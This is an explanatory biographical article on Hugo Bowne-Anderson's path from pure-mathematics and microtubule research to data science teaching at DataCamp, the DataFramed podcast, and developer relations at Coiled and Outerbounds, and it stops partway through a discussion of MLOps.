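# Hugo Bowne-Anderson: from scientific research to data science education and LLM podcasting

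## Research in pure mathematics and cell biology

Hugo Bowne-Anderson is a data scientist, teacher and podcast host who trained in Australia as a pure mathematician and received a doctorate from the University of New South Wales in 2011. Bowne-Anderson then did research in cell biology at the Max Planck Institute of Molecular Cell Biology and Genetics in Dresden and at Yale University. Around 2016, Bowne-Anderson joined DataCamp, a company that teaches data skills online, and later worked at two software companies, Coiled and Outerbounds. Bowne-Anderson now hosts the podcast Vanishing Gradients and works as an independent consultant on data and AI.

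Some terms recur throughout this career. Data science means drawing conclusions or predictions from data using statistics, programming and knowledge of the field the data come from. Much of it is done with open-source Python tools such as pandas and scikit-learn, which are free software libraries that anyone may edit. Machine learning means building programs whose behaviour comes from fitting to data instead of from written rules. A large language model (LLM) is a machine learning model that is trained on very large amounts of text and produces text, code or instructions to other software. Evaluation means measuring how often a model or application gives acceptable results on a chosen set of cases. Data literacy is non-specialists' ability to read, question and use data. Evangelism and developer relations are company jobs that involve explaining a technology to its users through talks, writing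 and teaching, and bringing users' feedback back to the company.

### Orders on surfaces

Bowne-Anderson's doctorate took nearly four and a half years of weekly meetings with the supervisor, Daniel Chan. The university's repository dates the thesis, *The Explicit Construction of Orders on Surfaces*, to 2011, and the School of Mathematics and Statistics at UNSW lists it under pure mathematics. Bowne-Anderson submitted the copy on the preprint server arXiv in June 2011, but its title page is dated April 7, 2019, probably because software printed the day it rebuilt the file.

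Algebraic geometry studies shapes through the functions on them. The functions on each patch of a surface form a ring, so one can add and multiply them, and fg always equals gf. An "order" on the surface assigns each patch a larger ring, in which ab need not equal ba. This ring must be finitely generated over the ordinary functions, and multiplying a nonzero element by a nonzero function must never give zero. Once one allows division by functions, the ring must also become a central simple algebra, in which only the functions commute with everything and the only two-sided ideals are zero and the whole algebra. Square matrices are the standard example.

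The simplest version of one example in the thesis starts with the plane with coordinates x and y. It adds two symbols u and v with u² = x, v² = y and uv = −vu. Every element of the resulting ring, called an order, is a combination of 1, u, v and uv with polynomials in x and y as coefficients, so the order has rank 4. At a point where neither x nor y is zero, the order looks like the 2×2 matrices. It degenerates on the two axes, where geometers say it ramifies. They classify orders largely by their ramification curves, together with a covering of each curve.

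By 2011, the theory of orders was far more developed than the supply of explicit examples. Chan and Ingalls had extended the minimal model program, the standard method for classifying ordinary surfaces, to orders. An older result, the Artin–Mumford sequence, determines which ramification data can occur, but it proves that an order exists without providing an explicit form to compute with. After Chan constructed some examples explicitly in 2005, mathematicians could study the line bundles on one class of them, which Bowne-Anderson describes as entirely unfeasible before then.

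Chan's method was the noncommutative cyclic covering trick. Hamilton's quaternions show the idea in miniature. Start with the complex numbers and their symmetry, complex conjugation, which does nothing when applied twice. Add a symbol j that can move past a complex number only by conjugating it, and declare that j² = −1. The trick does the same on a larger scale:

- A surface Y replaces the complex numbers.
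- A symmetry σ of Y, which gives the identity after n applications, replaces conjugation.
- A line bundle L on Y, that is, a family of one-dimensional spaces with one over each point, replaces j. A function f that crosses from one side of an element of L to the other becomes σ(f).
- A multiplication rule replaces j² = −1. It identifies a product of n elements of L with a function on Y.

The sum of the functions on Y with L, L² and so on up to L^(n−1) is then an order on the surface Z formed by gluing together the points of Y that σ exchanges. This also requires a product of n + 1 elements of L to be the same whether one applies the rule to the first n factors or to the last n. In the cases that matter here, the order ramifies exactly where the covering of Z by Y does, so its geometry is easy to determine.

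Chan had mostly built del Pezzo orders, the simplest class, while Bowne-Anderson sought numerically Calabi–Yau orders. An order on the projective plane is numerically Calabi–Yau when the degree of the plane's canonical class, −3, and the contributions of the order's ramification curves add up to zero. Each curve contributes its degree times (1 − 1/e), where e is the ramification index. For an order ramified with index 2 along a sextic, a curve of degree six, the total is −3 + 6 × ½ = 0.

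The matching surface Y is a K3 surface that covers the plane twice and branches along the sextic. Finding the line bundle L is hard because a typical sextic gives a K3 surface with too few curves to supply any L except the trivial one. In *The Construction of Numerically Calabi-Yau Orders on Projective Surfaces* (2011), the companion paper to the thesis, Bowne-Anderson therefore starts with the desired Picard lattice, a table of how the curves on the surface should intersect. A theorem on K3 surfaces, the surjectivity of the period map, guarantees that a surface with that lattice exists. Bowne-Anderson then defines a symmetry of the lattice. Another theorem, the Strong Torelli theorem, shows that it comes from a symmetry of the surface, and dividing the surface by that symmetry gives the plane.

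In the smallest case, the lattice has three generators and the sextic has two tritangents, lines that each touch it at three points. Two curves lie above each tritangent, and σ swaps them. Subtracting a curve above one tritangent from a curve above the other gives a line bundle that σ turns into its inverse. The product of the bundle and its image under σ is therefore trivial, as the multiplication rule requires, and this yields one order. For each lattice rank n from 3 to 18, the paper constructs 2^(n−2) − 1 distinct orders on the plane ramified on a sextic, from 1 for n = 3 to 65,535 for n = 18.

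The thesis extends the method to other surfaces, including ruled surfaces and surfaces swept out by elliptic curves. Bowne-Anderson states that the vast majority of orders do not arise from this method. The work added computable cases to a theory whose general results others had proved.

### Microtubules in Dresden

Bowne-Anderson next worked on a physical problem involving microtubules, hollow protein tubes that help give a cell its shape and pull chromosomes apart when the cell divides. A microtubule usually consists of 13 parallel strands, or protofilaments, each a chain of tubulin dimers (paired protein units). In a dish with free tubulin, a microtubule grows slowly for some minutes and then abruptly starts to shrink, a switch biologists call catastrophe.

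Each dimer arrives at the tip with a small molecule, GTP, attached. The GTP later loses a phosphate group and becomes GDP, a reaction called hydrolysis. GDP-tubulin binds weakly and detaches from the tip at about 290 dimers a second. With GMPCPP, a substitute for GTP that resists hydrolysis, the rate is about 0.1 a second. Fresh GTP-tubulin at the tip therefore forms a stabilizing cap, and the tube falls apart when the cap is lost. How hydrolysis causes this collapse remained unsettled.

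In *Microtubule dynamic instability* (BioEssays, 2013), Bowne-Anderson, Marija Zanic, Monika Kauer and Jonathon Howard reviewed existing explanations of catastrophe, the sudden collapse of a microtubule, and proposed a new one. They compared every model with the same measurements. Microtubules live for several minutes, and more free tubulin lengthens their lives only moderately. Suddenly washing the free tubulin away causes catastrophe within seconds. Microtubules also age, so an old one is more likely to collapse in the next second than a young one. This rules out a single random event as the cause, since such an event would be equally likely at any age.

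In the coupled model, a dimer hydrolyses as soon as another binds on top of it. The cap is therefore always one dimer deep, and catastrophe happens when that dimer falls off. The rate at which it falls off does not depend on the tubulin concentration, so the model predicts the same lifetime at every concentration, but the measured lifetime varies with concentration.

The vectorial model confines hydrolysis to the boundary between GDP- and GTP-tubulin, a front that moves toward the growing tip. If the front is slower than the tip, the GTP cap keeps lengthening and the microtubule almost never collapses, but if it is faster, the cap soon vanishes. Real microtubules switch between growth and shrinkage over at least a twofold range of tubulin concentrations, so the model's front must move faster than the tip even at the highest growth rate in that range. The paper's example sets hydrolysis at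 43.5 dimers a second. At 7 micromolar tubulin the tip advances by only about 22 dimers a second, so the front gains some 21 dimers every second and the predicted lifetimes are orders of magnitude too short.

Random hydrolysis, in which every GTP dimer has the same chance of reacting at any moment, worked somewhat better. In the simulations, though, microtubules either barely grew or had lifetimes that rose far too steeply with concentration. The model gives about the right dependence on concentration if a catastrophe is assumed to occur whenever the last two dimers are both GDP-tubulin, but Bowne-Anderson and colleagues could find no convincing mechanism for this. A shrinking microtubule would often reach a surviving GTP dimer after 1.2 nanometres, a change too small to see, and start to grow again.

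Earlier theorists had combined these mechanisms with more success, but none of their single-strand models of the microtubule produced ageing. The Dresden model keeps one such combination, random hydrolysis everywhere except at the terminal dimer, and applies it to 13 separate protofilaments. A protofilament is permanently destabilized when its last dimer falls off and exposes a GDP dimer beneath. The microtubule collapses once 3 of the 13 protofilaments are destabilized.

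The mean lifetime of a microtubule can be calculated from one number, the average time T that a single protofilament takes to destabilize. With 13 stable protofilaments, the first destabilizes after T/13 on average, the second after a further T/12, and the third after a further T/11. Fitting the model to lifetimes measured at 12 micromolar tubulin gave T = 1,580 ± 30 seconds, so the mean lifetime is 1,580 × (1/13 + 1/12 + 1/11), or about 397 seconds. The probability density of lifetimes is (858/T)(1 − e^(−t/T))² e^(−11t/T). It starts at zero because a microtubule cannot collapse until three protofilaments have destabilized, and it peaks at about 264 seconds, whereas the density for a single-step process would peak at time zero.

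Given a lifetime of 232 seconds from a different set of experiments, the model implies a hydrolysis rate of 0.26 per second for each dimer. This is within the 0.1 to 0.3 that biochemists had measured, an agreement the fit did not guarantee. The model also distinguishes the part of the tip that protects a protofilament, which is two dimers deep, from the unbroken run of GTP-tubulin, which averages six to nine. People had tended to conflate the two. The distinction explains how a microtubule with a fair amount of GTP-tubulin can still collapse within seconds of dilution.

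The weak point is the choice of three steps. That number came from earlier work by Gardner and colleagues, including Zanic, and from a fit that compared two, three and four steps, but there is no mechanism that requires it. The paper also left open what the permanent damage is. A destabilized protofilament might stop growing, or it might keep growing with dimers that hydrolyse immediately.

Later research still treats catastrophe as a multistep process but has not settled its mechanism. *Ahead of the Curve*, a 2016 review, accepts that catastrophe takes more than one step unless proteins such as kinesin-13 catalyse it. Luchniak, Kuo and colleagues, in *Dynamic microtubules slow down during their shrinkage phase*, also describe a multistep process in which the tip ages, but Howard is an author of that paper, so it is not independent support. Ciocanel and Karamched, who have no such tie to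 Howard, regard the exact molecular basis of length-dependent catastrophe as not fully established in *Both sides now* (2026). They give two of the hypotheses that experiments support: motor proteins collect at the ends of long microtubules, and tips grow more ragged with length.

In 2013 Bowne-Anderson and colleagues concluded that single-protofilament models could not account for multistep catastrophe, but that now looks too strong. In *Topological edge currents promote exploratory search in microtubule dynamic instability* (2025), Zheng, Agudo-Canalejo and colleagues, again including Howard, agree that single-step models cannot reproduce the peaked distribution of lengths at catastrophe. But they reproduce it with a model of one protofilament in which dimers fall off faster as the cap gets longer. The 2013 model's assumption that the 13 protofilaments act independently is also in some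 doubt. In *Microtubule dynamics are defined by conformations and stability of clustered protofilaments* (2025), Kalutskii, Grubmüller and colleagues combined electron microscopy with simulation and found that neighbouring protofilaments form clusters at the tips, with larger and longer-lived clusters on growing microtubules.

### Yale and the turn to data analysis

Few records cover the Yale period. A speaker biography from the DataCamp years, AI Council's *Hugo Bowne-Anderson*, mentions applied mathematics research in cell biology at Yale and the Max Planck Institute, without dates or a job title. Bowne-Anderson probably supplied the text. Bowne-Anderson, Hibbel and Howard's *Regulation of Microtubule Growth and Catastrophe* (2015), a review in Trends in Cell Biology, is the publication that best fits the period. It covers the proteins that act on microtubules in cells, which the 2013 paper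 left out, and reports that most proteins that speed up growth also make catastrophe less frequent, and vice versa.

Bowne-Anderson very likely came to Yale by following Howard's laboratory from Dresden, but this is an inference from author lists. Howard's affiliation was Dresden in 2013. *Kinesin Kip2 enhances microtubule growth in vitro through length-dependent feedback on polymerization*, published in November 2015 by Hibbel, Bogdanova and colleagues with Howard as last author, lists both Dresden and Yale as affiliations. By 2025 Howard's affiliation was Yale alone.

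Bowne-Anderson's move from mathematics to data science is better documented, though only in Bowne-Anderson's own words. The thesis included an appendix of MATLAB code, and the companion paper used Maple, another commercial mathematics program, for one calculation. In a November 2017 Talk Python interview, *Paths into a data science career*, Bowne-Anderson described the programming of those years as minimal. This changed in Dresden, at an institute of perhaps 400 cell biologists and theorists that had hired Bowne-Anderson "ostensibly to do mathematical modeling". The biologists kept asking about other things, such as how to analyse images in MATLAB, estimate a statistical parameter, or even calculate the mean of a data set.

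Bowne-Anderson knew little statistics at that point but had the training to learn it, and began to do the analysis alongside the modelling. The data sets were too large for pen and paper, so Bowne-Anderson learned Python and R, a language for statistics, from online courses and other web material, and asked questions in the open-source communities around both languages. Around 2013 or 2014, by the same account, more and more of the students also began asking to learn Python or R.

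## Courses and the DataFramed podcast at DataCamp

Bowne-Anderson answered those requests by teaching, and near the end of the postdoctoral years ran workshops called An Introduction to Practical Statistics. According to the Talk Python account, these used the students' own data sets as examples. According to a second interview, Chat with Traders' *The Trader’s Guide for Learning to Code (with a Data Scientist)* (2018), the head of the Dresden laboratory took a professorship at Yale, and Bowne-Anderson followed and stayed for two years. A later biography also lists teaching at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, a biology research centre in New York State, and with Data Carpentry, an organisation that trains researchers to work with data.

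Bowne-Anderson met DataCamp's staff at the Open Data Science Conference and left with two or three job offers. The offers were partly the result of preparation. A sticky note on Bowne-Anderson's screen read "commit to GitHub today", a reminder to keep publishing code there. DataCamp had eight or nine people at the time and wanted to expand its Python teaching. By September 2018, Bowne-Anderson had worked there for two and a half years, which implies a start in early 2016, and the company had grown to 75 people.

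### The Python curriculum

DataCamp had two Python courses when Bowne-Anderson arrived. A year and a half later, it had around 30. Bowne-Anderson's job was to plan how the courses fitted together, decide which techniques each should teach, and choose the data sets. Many of the courses were taught by outside instructors, including Andreas Müller, a developer of scikit-learn, and people from Anaconda, which distributes Python software for data work. Bowne-Anderson worked with the instructors on calls and through GitHub, and wrote code, explanations and marketing material.

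The biographies are imprecise about who made which courses. The one for SciPy 2018, a conference on scientific computing in Python, credits Bowne-Anderson with having "spearheaded" over 25 courses, and the later one with having "developed" over 30. Either total is about the size of DataCamp's whole Python curriculum in 2017, so it must include courses that other people taught. Bowne-Anderson taught a smaller number, including *Intermediate Importing Data in Python*, which lists no other teacher.

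That course is about getting data from the web into Python. It covers scraping, or extracting data from pages written for human readers, and then APIs, which let one program request structured data from another. Learners practise on the APIs of OMDb, a film database, and the Library of Congress. In the last chapter, they collect tweets as people post them, then analyse and plot the results.

Lessons on the platform alternate between videos and exercises. After a video on APIs, for example, the learner might have to request the entry for one film and store its year of release in a variable. The learner writes the code in the browser, next to a working Python shell, and submits it. Software then checks the answer and returns feedback.

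DataCamp has published the checker, *pythonwhat*, as open-source software. It applies the course author's tests for each exercise to the learner's code and a model solution. For example, if the solution sets `x` to 4 and the learner sets it to 5, a test of whether both programs define `x` passes. A second test of whether the two values are equal fails and produces the message "Did you correctly define the variable `x`? Expected `4`, but got `5`."

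The feedback therefore depends on how well the author predicts learners' mistakes. In the 2017 interview, Bowne-Anderson gave the example of a learner who reads a CSV file into pandas with the wrong separator. The platform can point to that argument and suggest another, but only if someone has foreseen the mistake. This is presumably one reason he wanted to study DataCamp's records for the most common errors people make just after they first load pandas. Tests that check values also miss a lot. A learner who types in the film's year by hand passes the same test as one who retrieves it from the database, unless the author adds another test. Code that gives the correct answer may also be unreadable to anyone else.

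Bowne-Anderson favored browser-based courses because they let beginners write Python at once and feel capable of it, whereas a beginner working alone may spend 90 minutes installing software and then get an error message. Bowne-Anderson admitted to being biased in recommending DataCamp, and advised learners to take some courses, then do a whole project on a subject they care about, such as their own fitness-tracker data, and explain it to other people. Bowne-Anderson estimated, from experience rather than measurement, that somebody with a full-time job and five hours a week could get going in about six months.

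The only numbers on results are the learner counts in the biographies. Those for SciPy and PyData in 2018 list 170,000 learners reached through Bowne-Anderson's own courses, and the 2019 PyCon biography lists 300,000. The biography for a Dask summit, written after Bowne-Anderson had left DataCamp, gives "over 250,000", and the later biography gives over 500,000. A podcast guest page from August 2022 gives 170,000 again. Organisers evidently reuse old text, so a figure may be years older than the page it appears on, and these counts can't be used to measure growth.

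All of these biographies use the word "impacting" without defining it. The count could include everyone who opened a first exercise, and someone who took three courses might be counted three times. It is decent evidence that the courses had a very large audience, but it doesn't show how many people finished, or could do the work a month later without the browser's help. Learners gave *Intermediate Importing Data in Python* an average of 4.6 on DataCamp, but from only 35 ratings, and ratings measure satisfaction rather than learning. Finding out whether the format teaches better than a book or a classroom would require testing comparable groups of learners afterwards on unfamiliar problems.

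### From curriculum to podcast

By November 2017, Bowne-Anderson had moved to a new job at DataCamp as a data scientist and evangelist. He wrote tutorials and analyses, including one of the Me Too movement on Twitter, and looked for groups among DataCamp's learners. Some learners came once a week for a long session and others came daily for half an hour, which raised the question of whether the two groups needed different parts of the product.

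Bowne-Anderson also wrote code live on Facebook, where DataCamp had about 330,000 followers, while a colleague passed on viewers' questions. Bowne-Anderson thought the most valuable moments came when something broke and the audience watched the search for a fix, a process that prepared exercises mostly leave out.

The larger project was DataFramed, a weekly podcast. Bowne-Anderson reasoned that a data scientist at Uber might have no idea what data scientists at Netflix or in astronomy did all day. The show would therefore approach data science through the problems it tries to solve instead of looking for the best definition, a premise the University of Rochester quotes in its library guide. According to the trailer, DataCamp's *Introducing DataFramed*, the show would also explore where the field was heading over the next decade.

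DataFramed started around the beginning of 2018, finished its first season with episode 50 that November, and resumed in February 2019. The first guest was Hilary Mason, who ran a machine learning research group at the software company Cloudera. According to DataCamp's early listings, the next episodes were about online advertising, with Claudia Perlich, and trucking, with Ben Skrainka. Each episode was a conversation with one guest, and the 30 in DataCamp's *DataFramed* (2018) run from 48 to 70 minutes. A listener's review on up.audio describes short teaching segments between parts of the interview, such as a series by Emily Robinson of DataCamp on A/B testing, in which a company shows two versions of something to randomly chosen users and compares the results. Bowne-Anderson also published transcripts, and *Articles by Hugo Bowne-Anderson* has them up to at least March 2019.

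The episode with Derek Johnson, an epidemiologist at Doctors Without Borders, shows why the premise was useful, since a definition of data science built around algorithms would have left out most of his team's work. Johnson was studying what keeps people in Lahe Township, Myanmar, from getting health care. There was no database to query, so his team rode motorcycles into villages to collect data for a baseline health assessment.

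Andrew Gelman, a statistician and political scientist at Columbia University, appeared on the podcast in October 2018, a month before the US midterm elections. He discussed how to forecast a vote from polls when the people who answer don't represent those who will vote, and how statisticians can correct for this. In the last episode of the season, Cathy O'Neil discussed her book *Weapons of Math Destruction*, which is about algorithms that are important, secret and harmful, including ones that decide whether people keep a job or get a credit card.

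Bowne-Anderson hosted DataFramed for two years, according to the later biography. DataCamp relaunched it on April 26, 2021, with Adel Nehme as host and more emphasis on how data affects organisations, as announced in *New DataFramed Episodes*. Nehme now co-hosts with Richie Cotton, and Coursera's *17 Data Science Podcasts to Listen to in 2026* still mentions Bowne-Anderson as host of the older episodes.

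### What 50 data scientists can show

Bowne-Anderson drew on the interviews to make some general claims about the profession. Harvard Business Review published a first version in 2018 as "What Data Scientists Really Do, According to 35 Data Scientists", which the podcast Linear Digressions discussed in *The three types of data scientists and what they actually do*. Bowne-Anderson's talk at PyData in New York that year used the same title with 50 in place of 35. Episode 35 of DataFramed came out in August 2018 and episode 50 in November, so the data scientists counted in the titles were very probably the podcast's guests.

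Gelman's problem applies to this sample as well. The abstract for the talk calls the interviewees "leading data scientists" and "thought leaders", and a podcast host has good reason to choose such people. The guests included Wes McKinney, who created pandas, Brian Granger, a founder of the Jupyter notebook project, and the heads of data science at several well-known companies. An analyst who produces the weekly sales report at a regional insurer was unlikely to be invited. Fifty such conversations can show that certain kinds of work exist and provide good arguments about how to do it, but they can't show what share of data scientists do each kind or what a typical week looks like. Finding that out requires surveying professional data scientists about their time, tools and difficulties, as in the survey reported in *Who are we?*, which Kim and Gulzar (2018) presented at an industry conference.

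With that limit in mind, the list of tasks in Bowne-Anderson's slides is plausible and unglamorous. Data scientists collect and clean data, build dashboards and reports, make charts, build statistical and machine learning models, and explain the results to decision-makers. The slides divide this work into three areas, following Jacqueline Nolis, a consultant and DataFramed guest. Business intelligence gets data the company already has to the right people. Machine learning puts models into continuous operation, such as one that predicts how much a customer will eventually spend. Decision science uses analysis to help choose what to do, such as how to respond when some customers seem likely to leave.

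In 2017 Bowne-Anderson repeated the saying that cleaning data takes up 80 percent of a data scientist's time, and joked that for most people the figure was more like 95. In a survey published that April, TDWI's *How Do Data Scientists Really Feel about Their Work?* (2017), respondents spent an average of 53 percent of their time on tasks they disliked, including cleaning and organising data. Unless many of them enjoy cleaning data, it takes up well under 80 percent of their time. The survey is still consistent with the weaker claim that cleaning is a large part of the work.

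Bowne-Anderson also told beginners that they didn't need to master everything. His evidence was an anecdote from Sergey Fogelson, who managed a team of four at the media company Viacom and had said that a team in which everyone knew support vector machines, a machine learning method, in detail would be horrible. Fogelson's team included one person for visualisation, one for data engineering and one for machine learning. Beginners could therefore find out which part of the work they most enjoyed and apply for jobs in it. The slides also include a prediction of more specialisation, except in consulting, where Vicki Boykis, another guest, thought generalists had the advantage because they must first work out what the client needs.

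Bowne-Anderson wanted everyone to know practical statistics, including averages, spread, simple models and the bootstrap. The bootstrap can estimate how far the average height of 20 people might be from the average for their whole town. A short program draws 20 heights at random from the original 20, putting each one back after drawing it, so that some come up more than once and others not at all. It averages the heights it drew and repeats the process a thousand times. The spread of the thousand averages estimates the error. This method replaces a formula and works for many statistics besides the average. Bowne-Anderson thought that mathematics teaching spent too much time on calculus and too little on simulation and real data, and taught a PyCon tutorial in 2019 called Bayesian Data Science by Simulation.

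The question comes before any of this. In the 2018 interview, Bowne-Anderson described how LinkedIn, the professional networking site, first wanted its members to make more connections and then realized it needed a map of who already knew whom. The answer then has to inform a decision, which data scientists rarely make themselves. The slides therefore give a lot of space to communication and to logistic regression, a simple method for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. Managers can follow a logistic regression, though more complex models may predict better.

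### Data literacy and ethics

The argument also applied to people who would never become data scientists. David Robinson, an early guest, talked about a future in which people need data literacy as they now need reading. Bowne-Anderson's slides end with a similar point from Jonathan Cornelissen, DataCamp's chief executive, that companies don't leave all writing to professional writers and so shouldn't leave all analysis to professional data scientists. The comparison alone is weak evidence, and DataCamp sells the training that other employees would need.

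The slides include a more persuasive example, credited to the statistician Michael Betancourt. A breathalyser never misses a drunk driver but wrongly flags 5 percent of sober ones, and 1 driver in 1,000 is drunk. If police stop 1,000 drivers at random, about 50 sober drivers test positive along with the one drunk driver, so the chance that a driver who tests positive is drunk is 1 in 51, or just under 2 percent. Most people guess far higher because they ignore how rare drunk drivers are. A juror or a police officer could use this reasoning without writing any code, so the example supports teaching people to reason about probability more than teaching everyone Python.

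The slides treat the 2016 US election in the same way. The forecasting site FiveThirtyEight gave Trump a 28.6 percent chance, slightly more than the chance of two heads from two coin tosses. Other forecasts gave Clinton up to a 95 percent chance, and people spoke as if all the experts had agreed on the winner and differed only in how sure they were. Bowne-Anderson is right that a 28.6 percent event should not astonish anyone, but judging whether 70 or 95 percent was the better forecast requires a long run of forecasts and outcomes rather than one election.

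Bowne-Anderson also worried about how easily professionals fool themselves. One slide about when to schedule meetings with decision-makers cites a 2011 study by Danziger and colleagues, famous for finding that judges grant parole less often as a session wears on. The next slide cites a reply by Weinshall-Margel and a co-author, who pointed out that prisoners without lawyers usually go last in each session and are less likely to get parole anyway. Analysts also risk being misled when they find a pattern in a data set and then confirm it on the same data. The remedy, in the words of Cassie Kozyrkov, then Google Cloud's chief decision scientist, is "Split your damned data", which means looking for ideas in one part and testing them on another. Bowne-Anderson compared the state of the industry to medicine before randomised controlled trials and warned of a credibility crisis.

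The slides' example on ethics is COMPAS, a score that predicts whether an offender will commit another crime and that informs parole decisions. A high score can keep someone in prison, which illustrates O'Neil's remark that data science "doesn't just predict the future. It causes the future." O'Neil proposed auditing such algorithms with a table that has a row for each group affected and a column for each concern, so that the auditor has to consider, say, what a false alarm means for the prisoner as well as for the parole board. Omoju Miller of GitHub wanted something like a Hippocratic oath. DrivenData, a company that runs data science competitions for social causes, had built Deon, a tool that adds an ethics checklist to a project. Bowne-Anderson thought that standards had to come from inside the profession as well as from legislators and grassroots movements, but left open whether they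 should be oaths, checklists or codes of conduct.

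## Explaining data and machine learning software at Coiled and Outerbounds

In the spring of 2020, Bowne-Anderson left DataCamp for Coiled, a company a few months old that was building a cloud service around Dask, an open-source Python library for large computations. Bowne-Anderson had already done evangelism at DataCamp, and the new job added marketing. A Dask conference biography gives the title as Head of Marketing and Data Science Evangelism. According to The Org, an online directory of company staff, Bowne-Anderson stayed until October 2021 and became Head of Developer Relations at Outerbounds in February 2022. Outerbounds supports Metaflow, an open-source library for building machine learning applications. SciPy's 2022 and 2023 biographies list the Outerbounds job as current, and its 2025 biography lists it among past roles.

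### How Dask divides a computation

Pandas normally loads a whole table into memory and does most of its work on one processor core, so a table larger than the memory won't load and a long calculation leaves the other cores idle. Matthew Rocklin released the Dask library in January 2015, according to BigDATAwire's *Coiled Finds Traction in Deploying Dask at Scale* (2022), and later became Coiled's chief executive. In Talk Python to Me's *Dask as a Platform Service with Coiled* (2020), Bowne-Anderson quoted Rocklin's three goals for Dask: the technical goals of using all the cores and handling data that don't fit in memory, and the social goal to "invent nothing". Dask therefore copies the commands of pandas and similar libraries, so their users have little to learn.

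An exercise in a Dask tutorial computes average flight delays from a set of files. With four files and some made-up numbers, it might look like this:

| File | Flights | Total delay in minutes | Mean delay in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 2,400 | 8 |
| 2 | 100 | 2,000 | 20 |
| 3 | 400 | 4,000 | 10 |
| 4 | 200 | 1,200 | 6 |
| All | 1,000 | 9,600 | 9.6 |

Dask reads each file separately and reduces it to two numbers, the total delay and the count of flights. It then sums the four totals and the four counts separately, and divides 9,600 by 1,000 to get a mean delay of 9.6 minutes. Averaging the four means would give 11 minutes, which is wrong because the 100 flights in the second file would count as much as the 400 in the third.

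Dask first builds a task graph, which lists the tasks and shows which ones need results from others. It runs the graph only when the user asks for the answer. A scheduler then starts each task as soon as its inputs are ready. A laptop with four cores can process all four files at once, and a cluster can process them on different machines. A single core has to process them one at a time, but it needs to hold only one file and a few totals in memory. For some calculations with many pieces, Dask combines the results in groups, by default eight at a time, so that no single task has to receive all of them.

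This only works for calculations where the results from each file can be combined into the result for all the data. The median delay can't be calculated this way, because the medians of four files don't determine the median of all the flights. Sorting a large table is also awkward, since rows have to move between machines, which can take longer than the arithmetic.

### What Coiled added

Dask already worked well on one computer, and Rocklin said in 2020 that the median Dask cluster was a single laptop. Using many machines was harder. In Podcast.__init__'s *Growing Dask to Make Scaling Python Data Science Easier at Coiled*, Rocklin described a capable data scientist who learns to start machines in the cloud, finds that they lack scikit-learn, fixes that, and then finds that they run a different version of Python. After a couple of days everything works. A month later the IT department discovers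 that the machines are still running and have cost around $10,000, and that the data scientist's credentials have been exposed on them.

Coiled took over this work. The user typed a command in Python on a laptop, and Coiled rented a cluster of machines from Amazon, installed the user's chosen libraries on them and set up secure access to the data. By default it shut down a cluster left idle for 20 minutes. Managers could see what each cluster cost and set limits.

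Bowne-Anderson made two arguments for such a service. The first was that data scientists do their best work when absorbed in a problem, and having to configure servers breaks their concentration. The second was that Python's data tools don't meet all of a large company's needs. Scientists wrote most of these tools to answer their own questions, so the tools suit individual researchers. A large company also has an IT department that worries about network security and managers who want to know what people are spending. It may also want a contract, and Rocklin pointed out that Ford can't sign one with Dask because Dask is not a legal entity.

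The best evidence for the second argument comes from Pangeo, a collaboration of earth scientists and software developers that Rocklin worked on before Coiled existed. Its members put Dask and shared notebooks on the cloud for anyone in the field to use, and some 50 groups joined within about six months. The organisers then had to control who could use the system, run clusters on several continents and reconcile the different software that oceanographers and satellite specialists wanted. Bitcoin miners also found the system because it had been left open. These problems arose when nobody was trying to sell a solution. They don't show that the solution has to come from a company, though, and a university with a well-run cluster and helpful IT staff already has much of what Coiled offered.

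Bowne-Anderson also gave advice that could have turned customers away from Coiled. Asked whether to spread machine learning over many machines, he said he always answered no unless it was necessary. To find out, one can train the model on increasing amounts of data and plot its accuracy. If accuracy stops rising at 200,000 rows and a laptop can handle a million, renting a cluster to train on 50 million is probably a waste. The test costs little and doesn't require buying a product. It can mislead if a larger model would have kept improving with more data, and it doesn't apply to someone who has to process all 50 million rows anyway, for example to send each customer a bill.

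In the same interview, Bowne-Anderson joked about feeling like Two-Face, the Batman villain, with one face for marketing to companies and another for the open-source community. He had asked whether Dask's Twitter account could repost Coiled's articles about Dask users. Rocklin, who helped run the account, refused because of the conflict of interest and told him to ask another maintainer. Dask's developers, who worked for several companies, had already discussed how to handle such requests. Rocklin also disliked the common pricing practice of adding a percentage to the customer's cloud bill, because Coiled would then earn more when customers' programs ran inefficiently, but he had not yet settled on an alternative.

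### From a notebook to a dependable service

At Outerbounds the difficulty was more in keeping a model running reliably after it first worked than in the size of the data. Data scientists usually develop models in notebooks, documents where they run code piece by piece and see the results below each piece. Suppose a notebook contains a model that predicts a shop's sales for the next week. Before the shop can rely on it, the model has to run every night on new data, without its author, and keep working if a machine fails. Someone also has to be able to find out why a forecast looks strange.

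In Outerbounds' *Helping scientists do better science*, written when he joined the company, Bowne-Anderson argued that good tools existed for nearly every part of this job but that "the last mile is missing". Each team joined the parts in its own way, and the result was fragile. He compared this to building cars by hand before the production line. In August 2022 he discussed the problem with Savin Goyal, Outerbounds' co-founder and chief technology officer, in ZenML's *Building MLOps Tools with Outerbounds*. They talked mainly about how hard it is to build one tool that covers everything from collecting data to training and deployment and back again. The host, whose own listeners used a different tool for the same work, thought the problem was by no means solved.

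Goyal and others had developed Metaflow at Netflix. Its users write a workflow as a series of steps, each a piece of ordinary Python. The sales forecast might have a step that loads the data, one that trains several models, one that picks the best and one that writes out the predictions. When a step finishes, Metaflow saves the values it produced, such as the table of sales or the trained model, under that run's number. For runs on remote machines, it also saves a copy of the code. Someone puzzled by Tuesday's forecast can compare its data, model and code with Monday's. If the third step crashes, its author can fix it and resume from there without training the models again.

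The workflow's author can also request computing power for each step. Loading the data may need one processor, while training may need a lot of memory and a graphics processor, so Metaflow can run the two steps on different machines. It can also run many copies of a step at once. *MLOps and DevOps* (Tuulos and Bowne-Anderson, 2021) gives the example of a company that trains a model for each of 200 countries and tries 100 settings for each, which makes 20,000 separate tasks. To run the workflow every night, the author hands it to a scheduling system such as Argo. Running the workflow reliably does not make its forecasts accurate.

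### Why changing data makes a difference

Ville Tuulos, the co-author, had run machine learning infrastructure at Netflix and became chief executive of Outerbounds. Their article is Bowne-Anderson's fullest argument about data infrastructure. It starts from DevOps, a set of practices that let software teams release changes often and safely through monitoring and automated testing and release. MLOps is the attempt to do the same for machine learning. Tuulos and Bowne-Anderson ask why MLOps needs a separate name. A machine learning application is mostly Python code that engineers operate much like any other service, so perhaps data scientists should simply learn DevOps.

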